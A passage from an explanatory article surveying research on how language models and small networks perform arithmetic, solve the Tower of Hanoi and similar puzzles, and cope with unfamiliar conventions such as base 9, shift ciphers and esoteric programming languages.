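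4. It does the same with 35, 41, 42 and 52 in place of 14, and adds up the scores. With 14 alone, the wrong answer 29 would score 0.998, nearly as much as 37. Over all five, if they count equally, 37 scores 5 and 29 scores about 1.4.

The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they deleted all the others. They also found that the network had built up the method gradually while it still relied on memorized answers, and that its accuracy rose suddenly when training removed those answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a different kind of network, one that generates images.

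The training data contained pairs of numbers and their sums, with no trigonometry and no explanation of how to add. The network found a method that nobody had given it, which supports the view that learning a procedure from examples is more than recall. But the method works only for a clock with 113 hours, so Maltoni and Ferrara are wary of calling it an algorithm. A person who understands clock arithmetic can switch immediately to a clock with 97 hours, while this network would need new training.

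### How language models handle carries

A network trained only on arithmetic may not resemble a language model, which learns arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J) on short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much this changed the model's answer.

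About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the correct answers. One neuron responds strongly to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more probable as answers. Others respond when one of the two numbers being calculated with falls within a certain range. The answer comes from the neurons' combined effects, not from any single neuron. For instance, if another neuron made numbers ending in 8 more probable, it and the first neuron would together raise the probability of 158, 168 and 178 the most, and a third could make 158 the most probable answer.

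Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorize the sums nor follow a robust algorithm. Such heuristics can handle pairs of numbers that were not in the training data, but they are not guaranteed to cover every case. The finding concerns numbers up to about 1,000 and answers that a model gives in one step, which is more like mental arithmetic than working out a sum on paper.

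With longer numbers, a model has to handle carries in an awkward order. People add from right to left, but language models normally write the answer from left to right, so the first digit depends on columns that come later. In 3,567 + 2,438, the last three digits of the two numbers add up to 1,005, just enough to carry a 1 into the thousands. If the second number were 2,428, they would add up to 995 and there would be no carry.

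In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 problems with three ten-digit numbers to add. They found that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity. In the example, this would be 1.005 or 0.995, where the schoolbook method has 1 or 0. The model's estimate is slightly noisy, and if the noise pushes it past a whole number, the digit is off by one. Errors did cluster where the quantity was close to a whole number. Simple programs trained on the model's internal activity could recover the correct digit even in cases where the model wrote a wrong one. Qwen3-4B therefore has most of the parts of column addition, including the sum of each column, but it estimates the carry instead of deriving it.

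### Learning to multiply

Multiplication is harder because so many digits interact. Number the digits of two four-digit numbers from the right, as a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃. Digit k of their product is then

c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10

where s_k is the sum of all products a_i × b_j with i + j = k, r_(k−1) is the carry from the column to the right, and "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. The carry depends on all the columns further to the right, so the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the 16 products.

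Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on this task. A network trained only on problems and answers got less than 1% of products completely right, and increasing it from two layers to 12 made no difference. It learned the first digit and last three digits of the product, but never the four in between. An earlier team reached at most 95% with a network of two billion parameters.

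A two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when the researchers trained it with implicit chain of thought. Chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. In the implicit version, the training examples at first include every step (for 12 × 34, they give 48, then 360, then the total of 408). The researchers remove a few more steps on each pass until only the problem and the answer remain, so the network has to do the steps internally. In the successful network, the first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at particular positions in the text, and the second layer retrieves the results it needs for the next digit. The failing network had no such structure. The researchers then trained that network to also predict the running sum at each digit, which raised its accuracy to 99%, according to the University of Chicago's account of the work.

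The network trained on disappearing steps comes closest to learning the schoolbook algorithm, since it forms the partial products and combines them, but it was trained with worked examples. The layout of the problem also matters a lot. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication looks hard for transformers only because they receive the digits in a single line. When the products of the digits are laid out in a grid, a network with 321 parameters can do long multiplication. A network that small has no room for wider abilities, so being able to multiply isn't much evidence of them. Failure under standard training is also weak evidence that a model lacks them, because changing the layout or the training goal can remove the failure.

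All-or-nothing scores can also hide how much a network has learned. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with about 10.6 million parameters that scored 0.0% on multiplication. In problems such as 983 × 43, it correctly split up the numbers, multiplied the digits and counted the zeros, but it failed on the last line, where it had to add as many as nine numbers in one step.

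### Long sums in frontier models

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, February 2026), a paper from a team at Google, tested addition in large commercial models. The team generated 100 random addition problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits and told the models to write just the answer. Without a tool, every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. GPT-5's accuracy ranged from roughly 70% to 100%, depending on the length. It didn't fall steadily, and some models did better on certain longer numbers than on shorter ones.

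Two types of error account for most of the mistakes:

- **Misalignment.** The model adds the numbers as if one of them had moved sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but if the first number moves one place to the left, the answer begins 5,679.
- **Close carry.** The model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

Misaligned numbers and wrong carries together explain 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly got carries wrong, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers. Some of the remaining errors were answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

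GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its software splits a number into groups of three digits before the model processes it, and a leftover group of one or two digits makes misalignment more likely. The carry errors looked more like random slips. Bie and colleagues selected sums, typically about 75 digits long, that had 15 borderline columns. They found that several models failed at each such column with roughly the same probability, regardless of what happened at the others. Small error rates therefore compound over a long sum, as they do in a long calculation of pi.

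The study does not report how much the models reasoned before they answered, and the amount of reasoning can completely change the result. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight frontier models on 500 problems per task, using numbers with up to about 15 significant digits, many of them decimals. Where possible, they ran each model once with as much reasoning as it allowed and once with as little. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for four of the models, and the average number of tokens they wrote per multiplication with long reasoning.

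| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, long reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, long reasoning | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |

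Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but couldn't rule out that the commercial ones used them out of sight, so they treat those results as upper limits. If GPT-5 did obey, it can multiply long numbers reliably only when it writes out the steps. Studies of what goes on inside networks mostly concern arithmetic done without written steps.

A single model may also use several methods. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a simple formula predicted how accuracy falls as the numbers being added get longer for two models, but not for Gemini Pro. The formula did fit Gemini Pro when the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit procedure and avoided the word "addition". Without such a prompt, Gemini Pro may switch methods depending on the length of the numbers. If it does, the question of whether it has learned "the" algorithm has no single answer.

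All these large models date from about 2025 or earlier, and newer ones seem to do better. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tests models on seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 up to two nine-digit numbers, with five tries at each. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite only 10. In May 2025 no model had solved the hardest problem, but the software had rounded that problem's expected answer, so the earlier scores may be too low.

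A model could get a perfect score on so few problems and still have a substantial error rate. If the tries were independent, a model that got 8% of such answers wrong would have about a 5% chance of scoring 35 out of 35. If a model always does equally well or badly on all five tries at a problem, there are only seven independent results, and even a model that fails on 35% of problems would have about the same chance of a perfect score. The numbers were also poorly chosen. Six of the seven problems use digits in counting order, and the hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is a well-known curiosity whose answer is on the web. With random numbers, the model would have been much less likely to be reciting a memorized answer.

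A later and much larger test covers only small open models. In October 2026, *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) gave five of them 16,991 multiplications, with no room to write out steps. The best model got 60.8% right. Another, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still odd or even as it should be 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. The model had evidently picked up the rough size of the product and some of its finer structure without the exact digits. The Llama and Gemma models didn't show this odd-even pattern, and the noisy-carry explanation that works for addition failed for multiplication.

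### Slips, scratch paper and calculators

Critics can argue that a model that had learned the schoolbook method would not make these mistakes, since the method is the same for 100 digits as for three. Bie and colleagues conclude that current models haven't found a reliable way to add and fall back on error-prone strategies. The kinds of error support this conclusion. For someone adding from right to left on paper, a column that adds up to 9 is no harder than one that adds up to 7, but it is harder for a system that estimates carries from the left, as Qwen3-4B does. The errors also depend on whether the number of digits is a multiple of three, which makes no difference to the schoolbook method.

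The opposing argument is that people make mistakes in long sums too, as Shanks did when calculating pi. Hardly anyone could write down the sum of two 75-digit numbers from left to right without notes or corrections. Even with paper, multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 single-digit products and a lot of adding, and many people would get it wrong. By that standard, GPT-5's 97.8% is impressive.

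A model's failure at long arithmetic is weak evidence against general intelligence if the model couldn't write out its steps, as with reciting pi from memory, but stronger evidence if it had plenty of room to do so. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote almost 12,000 tokens per multiplication and still got more than half wrong, which counts against it more than GPT-5's score of 14.2% without reasoning counts against GPT-5. It would help to know whether a model can find and correct its own mistakes when asked to check, as a careful person can.

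In practice, a model can use a calculator. Bie and colleagues also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that can run code. It usually wrote a short program to do the calculation, and it did much better than the other models. It still made some errors when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. When a model uses a tool, a correct answer shows only that it set up the right calculation, as when it writes a program to compute pi.

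Kreitner and colleagues call both calculators and long reasoning "crutches". A model with a calculator has to identify each calculation, set it up and wait for the result, and it can't work with the intermediate numbers internally. Long reasoning uses thousands of tokens on one multiplication, which leaves less room for the rest of a scientific problem. These are good reasons to build models that are better at arithmetic, but they concern speed and computing resources. An engineer who needs a calculator for every multiplication is slower than one who doesn't, but may be just as intelligent.

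Bie and colleagues have a stronger objection to relying on tools. They accept that a calculator or special training would probably fix addition, but they use addition as a probe because its errors are easy to detect. A model that can win medals in mathematics but still misaligns two numbers may have similar weaknesses in tasks where answers are harder to check and no calculator exists. Developers can't patch weaknesses they don't know about. On this view, a wrong sum matters mainly as a warning that the model may fail at other long, exact procedures, and a calculator would correct the sum without making those failures less likely.

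## The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle that the French mathematician Édouard Lucas published in 1883. It has three pegs, with disks stacked on the left one in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the right peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. Like long addition, which repeats the same small step in every column, the solution consists of small steps, but each added disk roughly doubles their number.

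### How the solution works

The largest disk can move to the right peg only when all the others are on the middle peg. So the solver moves the smaller disks to the middle, moves the largest disk to the right, and then moves the smaller disks on top of it. Moving the smaller disks is the same puzzle with one fewer disk, and the solver splits it up the same way until each step moves a single disk. This method is called recursive because it uses itself on smaller cases.

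If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, the numbers run 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2^n − 1. Three disks take seven moves (disk 1 is the smallest, and each stack is listed from the bottom up):

| Move | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1. Disk 1 to the right | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2. Disk 2 to the middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
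| 3. Disk 1 to the middle | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4. Disk 3 to the right | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5. Disk 1 to the left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6. Disk 2 to the right | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7. Disk 1 to the right | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The table also shows a simpler rule. Disk 1 moves every other turn and always goes around the pegs in the same direction (here left, right, middle, left). On the turns in between, only one legal move doesn't move disk 1. Anyone who knows this rule can solve the puzzle without planning ahead, by looking at the board and remembering the last move. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

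### Apple's experiment

In June 2025 a team at Apple used the puzzle to test reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, along with versions of the first two that answer without long reasoning. They also used three other puzzles:

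- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row, with one empty cell between the colors, change sides by sliding or jumping.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver restacks lettered blocks in a given order.

Each model had 25 attempts at every size of puzzle, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked the moves and accepted any legal solution, even one longer than necessary, but a single wrong move meant the attempt failed.

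Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved the puzzle in 18.2% of attempts with eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more reasoning, then less, although they were well below their length limit. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on the easiest puzzles but failed sooner as the difficulty increased.

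Shojaee and colleagues then added the recursive method to the prompt as pseudocode, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy collapsed at roughly the same number of disks as before. The researchers found this surprising, since following a method should take much less work than finding one. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble both finding solutions and executing logical steps.

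The paper attracted unusual attention, including coverage in The Guardian and in The Wall Street Journal, where the headline was "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon" (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*). Some forecasters who think AGI has almost no chance of arriving within several years find the result with the supplied algorithm the most telling. They think language models do well on tests by memorizing answers and interpolating between them, and that a system with real intelligence would solve the puzzle once someone explained how.

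But the models had very probably already learned the method, since it is a standard exercise in programming courses. If so, the pseudocode added nothing new, and the lack of improvement suggests that they had trouble carrying the method out. As with pi, even rare errors would be enough to cause failure. A model that got 99% of its moves right would solve five disks 73% of the time and eight disks only 8%.

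Shojaee and colleagues reply that supplying an algorithm also didn't help with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. However, that algorithm was a brute-force search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends. The models still had to do nearly all the work, so their failure to improve is weak evidence that they can't follow instructions.

### Which objections held up

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its main objections are that the models ran out of room for their output, that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, and that the models could write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi.

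**Output limits.** At about 10 tokens a move, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so the list for 13 disks exceeds the 64,000-token limit. Apple's team has since removed the results for more than 12 disks. But the list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step of their reasoning. Lawsen corrected this after readers pointed out that models don't do that.

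The corrected version argues that models stop early by choice, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early would explain some incomplete answers, but hardly the errors with eight disks, where the first wrong move typically came after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports no truncated answers when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models wrote out whole solutions.

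Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, so the output limit can't explain the collapse. But their test was harder in one respect, because the recursive method starts from a full stack, and a model continuing from the middle must first work out which step of the method it has reached.

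The objection about impossible crossings was correct. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, River Crossing has no solution, and Apple's team had counted the models' answers as failures. The revised paper leaves out these sizes and notes that most models failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, even though Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river crossings are rare on the web. Lawsen argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes almost no thought, while Blocks World requires choosing among many options.

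Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better. It easily handled two-seat boats, did worst with five pairs and three seats, and solved a crossing with 100 pairs and four seats. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but very little reasoning, because with four seats one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, and nobody is ever separated from their own agent.

**Writing a program.** Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, and the models needed fewer than 5,000 tokens. The sample was small, but the result is easy to believe. Lawsen takes it as proof that the models' reasoning is intact.

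However, a model's ability to write a program that solves the puzzle doesn't necessarily mean it can list the moves. A recursive program describes the method in a few lines for any number of disks, and for this puzzle a model could write it from memory. The list of moves for 15 disks has 32,767 entries, and to produce it the model has to execute the method and keep track of the disks.

Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs for this reason. They compare a model that runs code to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands. The comparison works less well for listing moves, since a student who wrote out 1,023 moves by hand would mainly show patience. In practical work, it makes sense to write the program. The correct program and the incorrect list are both weak evidence about general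 intelligence, because the program is so familiar and the list depends so heavily on avoiding slips.

### A million moves without an error

Five months after Apple's paper, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported that they had solved the puzzle with 20 disks. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write long reasoning, and never asked it for more than one move at a time. Their system works like this:

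1. A program sends the model the rules, the last move, the current position and the simple rule about disk 1.
2. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.
3. The program discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the model is often confused when it produces one.
4. The program repeats the request until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It then uses the winning position in the next request.

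Suppose a single answer is correct with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree. If the errors are independent, the correct answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

About 1 in 1,000 typical answers was wrong. Without voting, a run of 1,048,575 moves would almost certainly fail. With a lead of two votes, the chance of a perfect run would be about 35%, and with a lead of three about 99.9%.

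The errors weren't completely independent. Move 10,241 took 18 votes because the model repeatedly misread a peg that held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and proposed putting disk 13 there. The correct move, disk 2 to the middle peg, eventually won the vote.

The result is strong evidence that a model can execute a very long procedure reliably if something checks every step. It isn't evidence of planning, because the researchers chose the strategy and divided the task into steps, and their program kept track of the position and counted the votes. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insights" from "execution" and say they tested only execution. They add that models usually suggest this strategy when nobody gives them one, which is plausible for such a well-known puzzle.

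In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the model divided up the work itself. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split each problem, voted on them and solved the parts. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of those with six digits. Choosing how to split a problem comes closer to planning, although textbooks also teach ways to split up a multiplication.

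### Steps that voting can't fix

Whether voting works depends on the kind of errors a model makes. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested four newer reasoning models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Every prompt included a complete strategy. For Checker Jumping, the strategy was a rule for avoiding dead ends, which is much more useful than Apple's brute-force search.

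In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step, even with 12 disks, so the correct answer would nearly always win a vote. In Checker Jumping, the models made almost no errors on most steps but got a few steps wrong more than half the time. On those steps, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. When o4-mini was asked for one move at a time and each move was chosen by vote, it solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each color but only 16% with 12.

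When the models failed on a hard step, they had usually chosen the right move but miscopied the board. For example, o4-mini would leave a checker out of a long row of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 would add one. Different models found different steps hard, and a model could often get a hard step right if it started a little earlier. With 15 checkers of each color, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

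Pushkin and Abbé used this in their system. When the votes on a single move disagree, the model writes out eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the system counts votes from these longer sequences. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each color, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones. The eight-disk limit was found in models from early 2025 and shouldn't be quoted as a limit of current AI.

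### Telling the causes of failure apart

A model can fail at a known procedure because the test is flawed, because its steps are unreliable or because it doesn't understand the procedure. A flawed test explains the failures on river-crossing puzzles that have no solution and on towers too tall for the output limit. For towers of eight to 12 disks, unreliable steps are the most likely explanation, since models get nearly every move right when they have the rule and handle each move separately.

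*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example in which the small model Qwen3-4B correctly listed the first 22 moves for seven disks, then moved disk 5 from the first peg to the third. The shortest solution makes that move seven moves earlier, so the model had evidently lost track of where the disks were. Someone with real disks would be unlikely to make this mistake, because they could see the disks on the pegs. In Apple's test, the models had to list only the moves and could choose whether to record the disks' positions.

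That only partly excuses the models. With eight disks, they had room to write down the position after every move and check it, as a careful person would. Their failure to do so counts against them, but it casts doubt on their ability to organize their own work rather than on their grasp of the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues' program organized the work for the model, so forecasters who doubt that AGI is near can still argue that current systems need people to organize their work for them.

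There are also signs of a lack of understanding. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns, the pair began to struggle at just four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. This looks more like a failure to plan, since occasional slips wouldn't produce that pattern. The awkward turn-taking setup may have contributed, though.

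To separate these causes, an experimenter first has to confirm that the puzzle has a solution and that the answer fits within the model's output limit. Asking for single moves from many positions, with the rule in the prompt, then measures how reliably the model carries out each step. Withholding the rule and starting from a jumbled position tests whether it can work out a plan, because a memorized list of moves won't help. Even an error the model makes every time doesn't prove that it misunderstands the game. GPT-5.2 consistently miscounted identical checkers, and Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering them would prevent many such mistakes. If it did, the mistakes would come from how the model reads and copies the board, and would be weak evidence about whether it understands the game.

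## The same task in an unfamiliar form

Starting the Tower of Hanoi from a jumbled position is one way to make a familiar task less familiar. Another is to change a convention, such as the number base or the programming language, while keeping the logic the same. Researchers then compare a model's scores on the two versions. (Tests such as GSM1k, by contrast, keep the usual conventions and only replace the questions.)

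A model that has learned a general procedure should do about as well on the altered task as on the original. The size of any drop in its score is an estimate of how much the original score depended on familiarity.

### Adding in base 9

In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. Adding the right-hand column gives 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine and three left over, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. The left-hand column gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. This is the method taught in school, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten.

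A model that answers 62 has probably added in base 10. The sum 21 + 34 wouldn't reveal this, because no column carries and the answer is 55 in both bases. A model can also get the right answer by converting to base 10 and back, though this takes more steps. It converts 27 to 25 (2 × 9 + 7) and 35 to 32, adds them to get 57, and converts that back to 63.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2) to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. They also altered ten other tasks. For example, the models had to write programs in "ThonPy", a made-up version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. They also had to draw objects upside down, place chords on a guitar with retuned strings, and check chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places.

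The models did consistently worse on the altered tasks, and in some of the arithmetic tests their accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks they still did better than chance, so some of their ability carried over.

A drop can also mean that a model misunderstood the instructions. To check for this, the researchers asked a simpler question about each changed convention. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18, for example, is 20. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so it had understood the convention but couldn't apply it reliably. The other models failed more of them, so their scores are harder to interpret.

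It is harder to rule out that the altered tasks were simply more difficult. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer. Comparing the altered tasks with one another avoids much of this problem. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses, even though base 9 is closer to ordinary arithmetic than base 8 is. GPT-4 also did best with the retuned guitar when the tuning was "drop D", which many guitarists use. Familiarity explains these results much better than difficulty does.

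A more ambiguous finding is that GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases as the numbers grew from two digits to four. Wu and colleagues read this as a sign of memorization, but less reliable steps in the other bases would produce the same pattern, because errors compound as sums get longer.

Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap, but the improvement had nearly leveled off by 16 examples. That suggests the models needed more than a reminder of how base 9 works.

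With some exceptions, the models that did better on the ordinary tasks also did better on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues therefore caution against dismissing ordinary tests, and describe reasoning and reciting as a continuum. This supports the moderate view that success on a familiar task is evidence of a wider ability, though the ability doesn't extend as far as the success suggests.

### Ciphers and school problems

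A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13, called rot-13, turns "cat" into "png", and a shift of 2 turns it into "ecv". Rot-13 is by far the most common shift online, because people have long used it to hide spoilers and the answers to riddles. McCoy and colleagues found in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that GPT-4 was much better at rot-13 than at rarer shifts, even though the method is the same.

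Rot-13 has one advantage besides familiarity. Since 13 is half of 26, shifting a letter forward or backward gives the same result. A model that confuses the two directions therefore still gets the right answer, whereas with a shift of 2 it would get every letter wrong.

McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem in another comparison by keeping the cipher the same and varying how probable the hidden message was as English. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable messages but only 13% of the improbable ones. A system that decoded one letter at a time would do equally well on both, so GPT-4 must have been relying partly on which words were likely. People deciphering a message also guess from context, but they can go back and check each letter. McCoy and colleagues still find it "remarkable" that a system built to predict the next word can do rot-13 at all.

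Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did substantially better than earlier models and improved most on rare versions of common tasks. But o1 was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the task or the answer was probable.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a team at Apple made smaller changes to GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. They turned 100 of its word problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. This hardly affected the best models (GPT-4o's accuracy went from 95.2% to 94.9%), but some smaller models lost several percentage points. The strong models had evidently learned more than the answers to the published problems.

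The researchers then added a clause that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this cut the accuracy of the worst-affected model by about 65 percentage points. The reasoning model o1-preview lost 17.5 points, the least of any model tested.

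That is a large loss for such a simple change, but it isn't a clean measure of familiarity. School problems seldom include a number that the solver should ignore, so a pupil might also assume that the five small kiwis matter. This mistake shows that a model is easily distracted or guesses at what the examiner wants, not that it can't add 44, 58 and 88.

### Ordinary programs in rare languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) made a much bigger change by asking for solutions in five "esoteric" languages, which programmers invented as experiments or jokes and hardly anyone uses for practical work. Its 80 short programming problems range from adding two whole numbers to sorting lists and evaluating formulas. The table lists how many public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub are tagged with each language, and the best score any model achieved.

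| Language | How its programs work | Tagged projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change numbers on a long tape of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any effect | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands lie on a grid, and the program can run through it in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Everything is a function applied to another function, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
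| Shakespeare | The program reads like a play, and the characters' lines do the calculations | 11 | 2.5% |
| Python, for comparison | An ordinary, widely used language | 684,596 | 100% |

The five models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Each received the full documentation of the language, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests for the problem. GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems in Python, and Kimi and Qwen solved 79. In the esoteric languages, no model solved any problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels.

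Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with an earlier study of Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples seem to help more when the new language resembles one the model can already use.

The perfect scores in Python rule out problems that were too hard or tests that were broken. To check that the documentation was sufficient, one of the researchers used it to write correct solutions to most of the problems. The researchers also let the models try each problem eight times, and the scores hardly improved. They concluded that the models had reached a real limit on their abilities, probably because the languages are so rare.

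But programs are also much harder to write in the esoteric languages. In Brainfuck, `[->+<]` adds the number in one cell to the number in the next by repeatedly subtracting one from the first and adding one to the second. To add 27 and 35, a program must also turn the typed characters into numbers, allow for minus signs and print the answer digit by digit. Python does all this in one line. Switching from Python to Brainfuck therefore turns a short procedure into a very long one, while switching from base 10 to base 9 changes only one rule.

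Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems have solved Olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries, so difficulty alone can't explain scores this low. That doesn't answer the objection, because a model can be good at hard mathematics and still make slips in a long program that it can't run. Their own results also fit the rarity explanation poorly. Whitespace has more tagged projects than Befunge-98, but it has the lowest score and Befunge-98 has the highest. They concede that separating rarity from difficulty would take an experiment with an invented language, so that researchers could control both its complexity and how much of it a model sees in training.

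### The same languages with tools

A few months later, the same group tested coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them edit files and run programs. In an early result on the EsoLang-Bench website, the best agent scored 13.8% on Brainfuck. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reports very different results with newer agents.

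They used the same 80 problems and every language except Unlambda, whose interpreter was too slow. An agent could run its programs as often as it liked, but it could submit at most three solutions to each problem and learned only how many hidden tests each solution had passed. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across the four languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. In Whitespace, where every model had scored zero without tools, three of the six agents solved every problem.

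GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck, put together from the two papers, show how much the conditions mattered:

| What GPT-5.4 was allowed to do | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write one program from the documentation | 2 |
| Revise it up to five times after seeing the errors | 5 |
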